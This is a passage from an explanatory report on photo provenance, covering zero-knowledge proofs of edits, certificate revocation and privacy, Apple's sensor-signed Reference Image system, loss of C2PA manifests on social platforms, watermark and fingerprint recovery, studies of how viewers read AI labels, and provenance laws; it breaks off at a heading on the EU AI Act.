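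Proving that the camera signed the original is the difficult part, because the proof has to reproduce the hash of about 90 megabytes of data. SHA-256 is fast on an ordinary computer but very slow inside a proof. VerITAS therefore has the camera use a different hash, built from simple linear operations. On the test machine, hashing a 30-megapixel picture this way took 4.2 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for SHA-256.

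With that change, Datta and colleagues could prove knowledge of the original's hash in 24 minutes, but checking the proof took more than three minutes. A second version took an hour to make the proof and only 0.22 seconds to check it. This suits a newspaper better, because it makes each proof once for all its readers. Proving the edit took another 2.3 minutes for a crop, 1.4 for conversion to greyscale and 5.8 for blurring a tenth of a web-sized picture, not counting set-up. The edit proof takes about two seconds to check in a browser.

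These tests used a machine with 131 gigabytes of memory. In *HyperVerITAS*, Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026) used a laptop to prove both the signed original and the crop for a 33-megapixel picture. This took 6.6 minutes and 27 gigabytes of memory. On the same laptop, VerITAS ran out of memory above four megapixels.

Greiner and colleagues also found a privacy leak in VerITAS. To convert a pixel to grey, the software takes a weighted average of its red, green and blue values and rounds the result. VerITAS publishes the rounding errors alongside its zero-knowledge proof so that readers can check the arithmetic. Someone might be able to combine these errors with the grey picture to reconstruct the original colours in detail. HyperVerITAS keeps the errors secret, though its prototype handles only cropping and greyscale.

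*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) presents signatures that stay valid after someone crops the picture. Their proofs are smaller and faster to check than those of the zero-knowledge systems, so they suit a newspaper that only wants to crop. They don't cover resizing or blurring, which news websites also need.

Neither VerITAS nor HyperVerITAS hides the photographer as described, because the reader needs the camera's public key to check the proof. Datta and colleagues explain that the newspaper could move the key into the secret part of the proof. Cameras would also have to change to support the new hash, since C2PA permits only SHA-2 hashes for its own data. A manufacturer could perhaps add the new hash in a custom assertion, which those rules don't govern, but ordinary validators wouldn't be able to process it.

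### Finding a bad key among anonymous ones

The features that protect the flood photographer also protect a forger. Suppose someone gets a camera to sign 500 fake pictures, and a fact-checker exposes one. If the camera used an ordinary certificate, anyone can search for other files that carry it, and the issuer can revoke it. Revocation affects all 500 fakes, although time-stamped pictures from before the revocation date stay valid.

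With one-use certificates, revoking the exposed fake's certificate affects only that picture. The other 499 look unrelated, and the issuer could find them only if it had kept records of which phone received which certificates. Those same records would endanger an honest photographer. With BBS signatures or a hidden certificate, the issuer can't even tell which member or camera produced the exposed fake.

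Stolen keys are easier to deal with if the owner notices the theft. A photographer who loses a camera can tell the agency, which can refuse to renew that member's credential. If every credential expires at the end of the month, the thief can use the stolen one for a few weeks at most, and the shared expiry date doesn't distinguish one member from another. Reporting and expiry don't help when the owner is the one forging images.

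An issuer that can't identify the bad key can still act against a whole group by revoking the certificate of the intermediate authority that issued the suspect certificates. That would be as drastic as Nikon's decision to invalidate every certificate for its authenticity service. Google has a milder option. The evidence from each phone includes how recently its software received security updates, so Google's authority could refuse new certificates to phones without a particular fix. Pictures those phones had already signed would be unaffected, including any forgeries like the one Buchanan demonstrated on the Pixel.

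Designers could also give a trusted party a special key that reveals who made a signature. That would make signatures traceable again, but a court could then order the trusted party to identify the photographer. Apple's shared signature, which the next section examines, is another attempt at a compromise.

### Checking for revocation without watching the reader

C2PA and its critics also disagree about how validators should check for revocation without revealing what readers view. An online query about an ordinary certificate reveals to the certificate authority that someone is looking at a picture from a particular signer. If the certificate is used only once, the authority also learns which picture it is. This strengthens C2PA's case for keeping these queries optional.

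Golaszewski and colleagues prefer downloadable lists, which avoid this problem. The validator searches the whole list on the reader's own device, so the authority learns only that somebody downloaded it. They propose making revocation checks compulsory and including methods that protect the reader's privacy.

C2PA says it forbids such lists because they can take a long time to download and may be too large to include in a manifest, not because of privacy. For ordinary certificates, the critics seem to have the better argument. If each entry takes 40 bytes, a list of 10,000 revoked cameras is 400 kilobytes, much smaller than a typical photograph. C2PA's objection is stronger for one-use certificates. If those 10,000 cameras had each signed 3,000 pictures with separate certificates, the list would grow to 1.2 gigabytes.

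C2PA itself also partly solves this problem by letting a later signer add a newer statement from the authority about an earlier signer's certificate. The newspaper could request one on the day it publishes the flood photograph. Readers' validators could then rely on it without contacting anyone, so the authority would see only the newspaper's query. If the authority revoked the certificate a week later, the newspaper could update the file on its own website, but copies elsewhere would keep the old statement.

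A validator can't use revocation lists or online queries to check a certificate hidden by a zero-knowledge proof, because it has no serial number to look up. The photographer could add a proof that the hidden number was not on that day's list. To cover later revocations, someone would have to make a new proof from the original signature and certificate, which a photographer in danger may already have destroyed.

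## Does signing inside the camera sensor improve the trade-off?

Signing inside the sensor makes a picture harder to forge, and Apple's version also hides from the public which phone took it. But photographers and readers have to rely on Apple, which keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture. Apple (2026) published the design, called Apple Reference Image, on 15 September. It works on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max.

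### From the sensor to a digital negative

Most signing cameras process a picture before they sign it. Each point on a sensor measures only red, green or blue light, so software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. The software also corrects for the lens, fits the range of brightness to what a screen can show, and compresses the file.

Apple argues that signing after all this would let an attacker feed false data into the connection between the sensor and the processor, or take over the phone's operating system and alter the picture before the phone signs it. Signing only the raw readings doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can view them until other software has processed them.

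Apple therefore splits the work into two phases. Suppose the flood photographer has an iPhone 18 Pro and has chosen to use Reference mode. The first phase takes place on the phone:

- The sensor restarts in a restricted mode that prevents its own firmware from changing the pixel data.
- The sensor signs the raw readings as soon as it captures them. Gregory explains that each sensor generates its own private key on the factory line and never releases it, while Apple certifies the matching public key.
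- The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom.
- The phone obtains evidence of the earliest and latest times at which the photographer could have taken the picture.

The phone collects a signed time-stamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and keeps the most recent one. The sensor signs that time-stamp along with the pixels, which shows that the photo was taken after the time-stamp was issued. After the capture, the phone requests a second time-stamp to set the latest time the photo could have been taken.

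If the first time-stamp is from 14:05 and the second from 14:13, the photographer took the picture in those eight minutes. The method also works offline, but less precisely. If the flood cuts off the mobile network from noon to six, the record only shows that the photographer took the picture sometime in those six hours.

A C2PA time-stamp sets only the latest time a photograph could have been taken, and Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone can replace it undetected. Apple's earlier time-stamp is part of the signed data, so a forger can't replace it without invalidating the sensor's signature. A reader could use the two times to expose a seven-year-old flood photograph posted as new, but couldn't use the system to find out which town it shows, because Apple doesn't rely on location data.

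### Developing the negative

The phone stores the signed bundle as what Apple calls a secure digital negative. If the photographer decides to "develop" it, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a service built to process personal data without Apple being able to see it. The servers check the sensor's signature and use a factory record to confirm that the sensor and security chip belong to the same phone. They then do only the processing needed to make the picture viewable. Apple's signing service signs the result, and every reference image has the same Apple signature.

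The photographer gets an ordinary photo, which they can edit, and a reference image, which they can't. In its announcement of the phone, Apple (2026) says the Photos app can display the two together. If a picture editor erases the bystander from the ordinary photo, the bystander remains in the reference image, so a reader can spot the edit without relying on the editing program to list it.

That is a much simpler way to reveal edits than a chain of manifests, but it's awkward for a newspaper that removed the bystander for their safety, because publishing the reference image would show the person. With C2PA, the newspaper could redact the thumbnails and leave the list of edits in place.

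In *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, Tsai (2026) wondered why any of this has to happen in the cloud. Apple's reason is that its servers can process the picture safely even if someone has compromised the phone. The shared signature is probably another reason. If every iPhone held the signing key, a thief who extracted it from one phone could forge pictures that appear to come from any iPhone.

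A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the cloud by showing that the phone processed a signed negative in a permitted way, without revealing which sensor signed it. But generating the proof is probably still too slow on a phone. Greiner and colleagues needed several minutes on a laptop to prove a simple crop of a picture smaller than 48 megapixels, the resolution of the iPhone's main camera.

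### What an attacker would have to control

| What the attacker controls | If the phone signs after processing | If the sensor signs and Apple develops |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's operating system | Can alter the picture before the phone signs it | Can't alter the pixels without breaking the sensor's signature |
| The connection between sensor and processor | Can substitute other pixels | Can't give substituted pixels a valid signature |
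| The sensor's private key | Doesn't apply, because the sensor has no signing key | Can sign false pixels, though Apple's fraud check may catch them |
| Apple's cloud software or signing service | Doesn't apply | Can get Apple's signature on false pictures |
| What is in front of the lens | Can get a genuine signature on a picture of a screen | Can get one too, unless the fraud check catches it |

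Apple's design helps most with the first two rows, because a forger often owns the phone and can work on its software for as long as they like. A picture copied from elsewhere, like the AI image that the Nikon Z6III signed, would have no signature from the iPhone's sensor, so Apple's servers would not develop it. A forger would instead have to extract the key from the sensor or add a false key to Apple's factory records, both of which sound much harder.

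Apple also runs a fraud check on the raw data. According to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, an AI model scores whether the data has the physical characteristics Apple expects from its sensors. If pictures from one sensor drift too far from what it should produce, Apple can revoke all of them. This adds a probabilistic judgement to a system that otherwise gives yes-or-no results.

Apple keeps the workings of the model private. Gregory considers this defensible because publishing them would help attackers. But the secrecy makes it hard for outside researchers to measure how often the model rejects genuine pictures, and a photographer whose pictures it rejects would struggle to challenge the decision.

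Most public evidence for the system's security still comes from Apple. DXOMARK's *Apple iPhone 18 Pro Camera test* (2026) gave the phone a score of 172 for picture quality, which has no bearing on whether someone can forge a picture. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the signing like Buchanan's on the Pixel. The lack of a known forgery after less than three months is weak evidence of security, since Buchanan's findings came out the year after Google launched the Pixel 10.

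### Who can link two pictures

If the flood photographer's wedding pictures were also reference images, comparing their signatures with the flood picture's would show only that Apple had signed them all. An ordinary camera certificate would link the pictures to each other.

Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, wrote that the system can also verify that several images came from the same iPhone. A commenter pointed out that, according to Apple, outside observers can't do this. But in a passage that Schneier quotes, Apple says its own revocation service must keep a private record of each photo's identifier and the sensor that took it. The service never has access to the image, and the record is not public.

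Google promises not to log such links for the Pixel's one-use certificates, but Apple can't do the same because it needs the record to find a forger's other pictures. Apple also has a factory record that pairs sensors with phones, and it often knows which customer uses a phone. Police looking for the flood photographer could therefore seek a court order for the records. If they already had the published picture and its identifier, they wouldn't need Apple to see the pixels.

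The digital negative is more dangerous than the finished image because its signatures are specific to one device. A commenter on Schneier's post quotes a warning from Apple that an undeveloped photo may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, regardless of the zoom setting. If the photographer zoomed in to keep a source out of the picture, anyone who receives the negative might still see the source. A photographer who wants to stay anonymous therefore has to develop the picture before sending it to a newspaper.

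After the photographer develops the negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it. Police who seize the phone during that time might find it. But a photographer in a copyright dispute may want to keep the negative, because it could help show that their camera took the picture. Another commenter on Schneier's post contrasted copyright holders, who want a strong link to the picture, with whistleblowers, who want no link. The finished image suits a whistleblower better than the negative does.

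### Revoking a forger's pictures

Apple's private record lets it withdraw all of a forger's pictures after a fact-checker exposes one, which an issuer of one-use certificates can't do unless it keeps similar records. If the forger had got one iPhone sensor to sign 500 fakes, the steps would be:

- The revocation service looks up the exposed picture's identifier and finds the sensor that took it.
- It finds the other 499 identifiers recorded for that sensor.
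- It marks all 500 pictures as revoked without publishing the name of the sensor.
- Viewers' devices check pictures against lists that they store themselves.

Apple can also revoke a single picture, according to a passage quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). The revocation lists are downloadable, as Golaszewski and colleagues recommended for C2PA, so Apple doesn't learn which picture a reader is looking at. Apple can also build the check into its own apps, whereas Nikon depended on other companies' validators.

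The lists have to identify individual pictures, because identifying a sensor would link its pictures together. They could still be fairly small, because people make reference images only when they choose to. If Apple revoked 10,000 sensors that had each produced 50 reference images, a list of plain 16-byte identifiers would take up 8 megabytes.

Apple says it can revoke a compromised device's images without revealing which ones came from the same sensor. That depends partly on how it updates its revocation lists. If it added 500 identifiers at once and nothing else that day, anyone comparing the old and new lists could guess that they came from the same sensor. Apple could avoid this by combining revocations from many sensors in each update. A forger isn't entitled to this protection, but an honest photographer whose phone someone else had tampered with might need it.

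One of Schneier's readers raised a more troubling possibility, that someone could compromise a journalist's phone to discredit all their evidence. Ordinary spyware should not be enough if Apple is right that the sensor's signature withstands an attack on the phone's software. An attacker would have to reach the sensor, fool the fraud model or influence Apple's decision. But someone who learns that Apple has revoked a picture can't tell from the list whether Apple had good reason.

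Revoking one sensor also wouldn't help if someone stole the key for the shared signature. Forgers could then sign pictures that no iPhone had taken, and readers would have reason to doubt every reference image signed with that key. Apple might be able to confirm which images are genuine by checking their identifiers against its private record. C2PA spreads this risk among many signers and authorities, although some of them will be less careful than Apple.

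### Depending on one company

Developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple answers that experts can examine the software that develops a negative and verify that it doesn't alter the picture. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can access the data sent there. These assurances are stronger than those most cloud services offer.

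An outside audit supports them only indirectly. According to a report published by Apple (2026), auditors examined the company's controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute, but the audit period ended on 30 April 2026, before Apple launched the new camera mode. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* also announces that some AI work will run on Google Cloud. If Apple ever developed negatives there too, photographers would have to consider Google's data centres as well.

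Photographers also need Apple to offer the service where they work. The feature was unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). People in the European Union could initially develop and view reference images but not capture them. A photographer who can't reach Apple's servers can still store a negative, but has no finished image to show an ordinary reader.

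Signing inside the sensor offers its strongest protection to people who can buy a new phone, and the cheapest iPhone with the feature costs $1,199. Owners of older iPhones can't add the sensor with a software update, and many of the activists and witnesses for whom WITNESS designed its first tools could not afford the new phone.

Compatibility is another problem. Cult of Mac reported from a test version of iOS that the system apparently wasn't based on C2PA, and one of Schneier's commenters thought Apple could have done it all with the open standard. C2PA could support some of it, for example by carrying a sensor's signature in a custom assertion, but ordinary validators wouldn't be able to check that signature.

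A newspaper that uses C2PA could check the reference image in an Apple app and then list the picture as an ingredient in its own manifest. Its readers would have to trust that the newspaper had made that check. Apple lets other developers build viewers for its phones, tablets and computers, so a newsroom with a Mac could use one, but a reader with an Android phone could not.

### Photographs of screens

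A sensor's signature, however secure, cannot stop someone from photographing a picture of something that never happened. If a forger photographs an AI-generated image of a flood on a good screen, Apple's guarantee that a real sensor took a real photograph at a particular time remains true. The time bounds could even make the deception more convincing, since they would show that the forger took the "flood photograph" that afternoon.

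People recognised the problem long before image generators. In the discussion of *Automated image testing with Verified Pixel* (2016) on the Linux news site LWN, one commenter pointed out that someone could print a doctored photo and take a legitimately signed photo of the print. Another, giraffedata, replied that a serious camera has distance detectors, so a forger might have to sculpt an elaborate replica of the scene.

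Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the fraud analysis checks for such recaptures. A check for only the characteristics of a genuine sensor would probably miss recaptures, because a genuine sensor takes them.

Sony has built something close to giraffedata's suggestion. Its *Camera Authenticity Solution* records information during the shot that helps verify whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. The camera signs its pictures in C2PA format, and the photographer can upload one to get a report with a shareable web address.

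The geometry of a flat surface shows how a test of this kind can work. If Z is how far in front of the camera a point lies, and x and y are the point's position in the picture, then every point on a flat surface fits

1/Z = ax + by + c

where a, b and c depend on the surface's distance and tilt. For a screen that faces the camera from half a metre away, a and b are zero and c is 2, so 1/Z is 2 everywhere. In a real flooded street, a kerb might be 2 metres away, a car 10 metres and a church 50 metres. Their values of 1/Z are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and those of all the other objects in the street would be very unlikely to fit a single flat surface.

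A test like this can flag an honest photo or pass a fake one. An evacuation notice taped to a door is as flat as a screen, so an honest close-up of it could look like a recapture. A forger could photograph a convincing model street, which has real depth, though building one takes much more work than buying a screen. The method also can't detect a staged scene. Sony says its reports verify how someone created a photo, not whether what it is claimed to show is true.

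Sony's approach is easier to combine with other C2PA tools. Photographers can choose most of what appears in a report, including whether to reveal information about themselves, and they don't have to show the original image. But readers have to trust Sony's analysis, much as they have to trust Apple's cloud. By December 2026 Sony was selling a signing licence for $24.99 a year to individual photographers as well as selected media outlets, with paid plans for more than a few reports. The licence covers still pictures but not video, so it can't help a witness who filmed the flood.

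## Do credentials survive sharing, and do viewers understand them?

The manifest that a camera signs for the flood photograph helps readers only if it reaches them and they understand it. Most social media uploads destroy the manifest, and the labels that platforms show instead can lead viewers to conclusions that the record doesn't support.

### Where the manifest gets lost

Suppose the newspaper posts its signed picture on a social network, a reader forwards it through a messaging app, and the recipient takes a screenshot.

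The manifest usually disappears on the social network, which decodes the JPEG into pixels, resizes the picture for different screens, and writes new files. The manifest store was in a segment of the old file, and software that builds a new file from pixels omits that segment unless programmed to keep it. To preserve the history, the network would have to sign its own new manifest, as a news website does when it resizes a picture. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this, but *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes adapting existing systems to handle manifests as slow and costly.

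A messaging app that compresses pictures does the same damage, while one that passes on the original file leaves the manifest intact. Nobody can recover the manifest from a screenshot, because the phone makes a new file from what is on its display and never opens the original.

How well a signal survives depends on the route a picture takes. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review from the company behind the messaging app WeChat, define a signal's durability as

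D = Pr[V(T(x)) = 1 | V(x) = 1]

where x is the picture, T is a change drawn at random from those it is likely to undergo on its way to viewers, and V is 1 if software can still read the signal. Suppose that of every 100 copies of the flood photograph, 60 pass through a network that discards manifests, 25 are screenshots, and 15 are direct downloads from the newspaper's website. The manifest's durability is then 0.15. Among people who only ever download from the newspaper, it is 1.

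### Tests on real platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test from that October. Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that its manifest named OpenAI and disclosed the use of generative AI. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

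One video can show that the system fails, but not how often. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test the same month and repeated it the following March (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded photorealistic images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for labels 24 hours later (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

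| Test | Uploaded material | Platforms | Posts with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One AI video | 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos | 5 | 169 of 516 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos | 5 | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 AI files | 4 | 36 of 59 (61%) |

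Labelling has probably improved, since every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of files in Indicator's second test than in its first. But the testers used different tools and platforms, so the percentages don't show a reliable trend. Instagram went from first in September, with 14 of 17 files labelled, to last in March, with 15 of 105 images. YouTube missed the one OpenAI video in September but labelled everything from OpenAI in March.

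Many of the failures come from mismatched formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* uses Indicator's March results to work out what each platform reads. Meta's image generator put the AI label in ordinary IPTC metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same label in a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn seemed to read only manifests, and Instagram only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest read both, but it recognised OpenAI's manifests and not Google's, which used a different version of the specification. IPTC recommends that generators write the label in both places.

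A platform can also read a manifest, show a label and then discard the manifest. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files they had posted, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into downloaded files, including as C2PA data. On the other platforms, viewers who saw an AI label usually had no record to inspect.

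All of these tests used AI-generated files and counted AI labels, so they don't show whether a platform would tell viewers that a camera took the flood photograph. LinkedIn is the most likely to do so. According to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, clicking LinkedIn's "CR" badge can reveal the camera or software, the date, and the organisation that issued the credential.

Labels are less common on the posts people see than on researchers' uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts, mostly about topics such as war, floods and elections, and examined 500 of them by hand. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes in that sample, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample was small and people can misjudge what is AI-made, but *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an earlier audit, found a similar pattern on Instagram, where three of thirteen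 AI posts carried a label.

### Finding the manifest again

If a file loses its manifest, C2PA lets software find the stored copy through a soft binding, which is either a watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a kind of hash that software calculates from the picture's appearance. Unlike a SHA-256 hash, it should change very little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture.

For the flood photograph, the process could work like this:

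- Before publication, the newspaper's software hides a short identifier in the pixels as a watermark, then calculates a fingerprint of the marked picture.
- It records both in the manifest, signs it, and puts a copy in an online repository.
- A social network strips the manifest from the file but leaves the watermark in the pixels.
- A reader's validator finds no manifest, reads the watermark, and sends the identifier to the repository.
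- The repository returns the manifest, and the validator checks the signature as usual.
- The validator compares the picture with the fingerprint in the manifest, in case someone has copied the watermark onto a different picture.

Awan and Collomosse describe a version of this design that stores the link between the identifier and the manifest's address in a distributed ledger, a database shared among many computers. If the watermark is missing, a validator can instead search the repository for a similar fingerprint.

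A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than one that never left the file, because the social network has changed the bytes and they no longer match the hard binding. The reader learns that the newspaper signed a picture that looks like this one. They can't rule out a small change made since then, such as a different name on a street sign, because a fingerprint that still matches after compression may also match after that change. C2PA forbids signers to use a soft binding in place of a hard one.

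The reader's validator also has to check for the right watermark. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that C2PA's list of soft-binding methods had 53 entries in September 2026, of which 44 were watermarks and nine were fingerprints. Only one of the fingerprints was an open standard for several kinds of media. Companies have often kept their watermark detectors private, because a forger with a copy of a detector can study how to defeat it. Google and OpenAI now let the public check files for their watermarks, but each company runs its own check.

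### False matches and missing records

A false match attaches one picture's history to another. Even a very low error rate adds up, because a fingerprint search compares the picture with everything in the repository. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match, and the repository holds N unrelated pictures, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^N

provided the errors are independent. With p at one in 10 million, the chance is about 1% for a repository of 100,000 pictures, 10% for a million, and 63% for 10 million. Real errors also cluster. In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, most false matches came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue. A dozen photographers standing on the same bridge during a flood could cause the same trouble.

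A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more genuine copies. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 10 million comparisons, the best fingerprinting methods recognised 75.5% of altered images. Their developers had trained them on data restricted to non-commercial use, and the best method without that restriction recognised 65%.

Watermark detectors produce false alarms too. The detector for TrustMark, one of the openly available watermarks in the study, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise validators to test for the specific identifier they expect. That works if a fingerprint match has already suggested which picture this is, but a validator that relies on the watermark alone doesn't know which identifier to expect.

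Using both watermarks and fingerprints helps because they tend to fail on different copies. At least one of them worked on 69% of a shared set of altered images, leaving almost a third without a history. The two can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed the open-standard fingerprint of 62% of images so much that it no longer matched, so a newspaper that fingerprinted its pictures before watermarking them could fail to recognise them by their fingerprints. Some watermark bits also came out differently on two common types of processor because the software converted colours differently.

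The watermark tests covered ordinary handling, such as cropping and compression. Young and colleagues expect that sophisticated attackers could defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

The repository can also fail. If the newspaper stops paying for storage, the watermark will still yield an identifier, but the identifier will no longer lead to the credentials. No common repository exists, and Young and colleagues leave open whether the industry should build a central or a decentralised one. Either would add to the privacy risks that repositories already pose for creators.

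### Microsoft's test for a high-confidence result

In early 2026 Young and colleagues set out which results should count as the high-confidence ones they want public tools to show. They imagined a file that a secure online service had created and signed. The file had a manifest, plus a watermark and a fingerprint that each led to a stored copy of the manifest. Checking the manifest could have three outcomes, and checking the watermark or fingerprint could have five. They identified 60 combinations of outcomes that attacks and errors could produce.

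Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence, and a fingerprint match is never enough for that. In all 20, either the manifest is still attached, with a valid signature and a hash that matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

If the newspaper signed the flood photograph on an equally secure server, the scheme would sort copies as follows:

| Copy of the picture | What the checks find | Confidence |
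|---|---|---|
| The original file | A valid manifest with a matching hash | High |
| The same file with only the manifest removed | A watermark that leads to a manifest with a matching hash | High |
| A copy that a platform has recompressed | A watermark that leads to a manifest, but the hash differs | Low |
| A copy with a damaged watermark | Only a fingerprint match | Lowest |
| A copy whose stored manifest has vanished | A watermark that leads nowhere, and no fingerprint match | None |

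Jia and colleagues warn that two signals that seem independent can fail together, for example when someone runs a picture through an AI model that redraws it. Counting how many signals agree would then give false assurance. Microsoft's scheme avoids this problem because every high-confidence result depends on an exact cryptographic match.

That strictness also makes the scheme much less useful on social media. The watermark helps only if the file's other bytes are unchanged, and most people see recompressed copies like the one in the third row. A public tool that followed the recommendation would show them nothing about such a copy. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable provenance for now.

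The scheme also suits AI companies better than photographers. Microsoft can vouch for a label on an image its own servers generated, but for a picture from an ordinary camera, even an exact match shows only that the record belongs to the file.

### Adoption by late 2026

Tools that write credentials have spread much faster than places that show them.

**Cameras and phones.** Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Young and colleagues list Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II among later models that do so. Nikon's Z6III and Google's Pixel 10 began signing pictures in 2025, and Apple introduced its own system in September 2026.

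**Editors and AI generators.** Adobe builds credentials into its Creative Cloud programs. Of the ten AI tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested in September 2026, six produced files with C2PA manifests: CapCut, Gemini, Grok, Runway and the tools from Adobe and OpenAI. Meta AI, HappyHorse and Kling AI added only ordinary metadata and sometimes a visible mark, and Luma added only a visible mark. Meta AI's files lacked manifests even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

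**Platforms.** Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reported in August 2026 that TikTok's systems had labelled more than three billion videos. That figure doesn't measure how many credentials viewers can open. YouTube began labelling AI videos automatically in 2026, even when creators don't disclose the use of AI, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it.

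*Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*, a European Broadcasting Union report (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2025), lists the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcasters WDR and DW among the standard's supporters. The British government announced on 6 October 2026 that it would test credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. Government Communications said people could use a free Adobe tool to check whether an item came from an official channel and whether anyone had edited it or used AI.

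The British trial will work best for people who get the file directly from the government. The people who most need to check a file are those who see a flood warning on social media and suspect it is fake. If they download it, they may find no credential, either because the warning is forged or because the platform removed the credential from a genuine one.

### What viewers make of the labels

Viewers and researchers have far more experience with AI labels than with camera credentials. A 2023 experiment by Feng and colleagues, cited in *Signals of Provenance* (2025), examined how provenance displays affect trust and judgements of accuracy. Most newer experiments test labels that mark content as made or edited by AI.

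Such labels do change what people believe. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels most such studies use, read an article. The half who saw it labelled as AI-generated rated it as less accurate, though the label had little other effect. LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews related work, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether or not they had to disclose it. Even an honest illustrator who uses AI therefore has a reason to leave the label off.

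In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels on images that accompanied true and false claims. As LeeYouk summarises the results, the labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. More worryingly, people became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. They also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. They were treating a label about an image's origin as evidence about whether the claim was true.

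Some viewers would make this mistake with a seven-year-old flood photograph posted as new. The photograph is real, so it would correctly have no AI label, and they would take the missing label as a reason to believe the caption.

Psychologists have found the same pattern with warnings on disputed news. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which people find items without a warning more credible when other items carry one. The effect persisted after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. Incomplete labelling could therefore do harm. Platforms left 23 of the 59 AI uploads in the September test unlabelled, and viewers used to seeing labels might trust those 23 more than if labels didn't exist.

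Camera credentials could have the opposite effect, making an unmarked picture look suspicious instead of real. If a feed used both kinds of mark, viewers would have to guess what a missing mark means. Young and colleagues say more study is needed on how people respond to a mixture of marked and unmarked content.

There is little evidence on whether people read a credential as proof of truth. LeeYouk showed 15 viewers nine posts each about the conflict between the United States and Iran, with varying amounts of detail on how the creator had used AI. Viewers consulted the disclosures, but those who approved of a disclosure didn't consistently trust what the picture showed. C2PA hopes people will separate these two judgments. But people asked to examine posts are likely to be more careful than people scrolling through a feed, and the disclosures were about AI rather than a camera's signature.

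The wording of a label also affects how readers respond. Altay and Gilardi, whose work LeeYouk also reviews, linked people's distrust of AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done all the work. More detail could correct that assumption, but in another experiment in LeeYouk's review, readers who saw detailed disclosures about a news outlet's use of AI trusted the outlet less and were less willing to subscribe, even though they had said they preferred the detail. They also checked sources more often.

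## Which laws require provenance marks, and on whose content?

Most laws on provenance marks cover content that AI systems make or alter. The European Union, China and California all have such rules, but only California's will also apply to ordinary cameras, starting in 2028. None of these laws currently requires the camera that took the flood photograph to sign its pictures, but the company behind the generative tool that removed the bystander may have to mark the result.

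| Law | Who must act | Content covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | AI services and online platforms | AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | 1 September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | AI-generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
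| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organisations that use AI professionally | Deepfakes, and some AI text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 942 | AI providers with more than a million monthly users | AI-generated or altered images, video and audio | 2 August 2026 |
| California's AB 853 | Platforms with more than two million monthly users | Any content that arrives with provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
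| California's AB 853 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Photographs, video and audio from new devices | 1 January 2028 |

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

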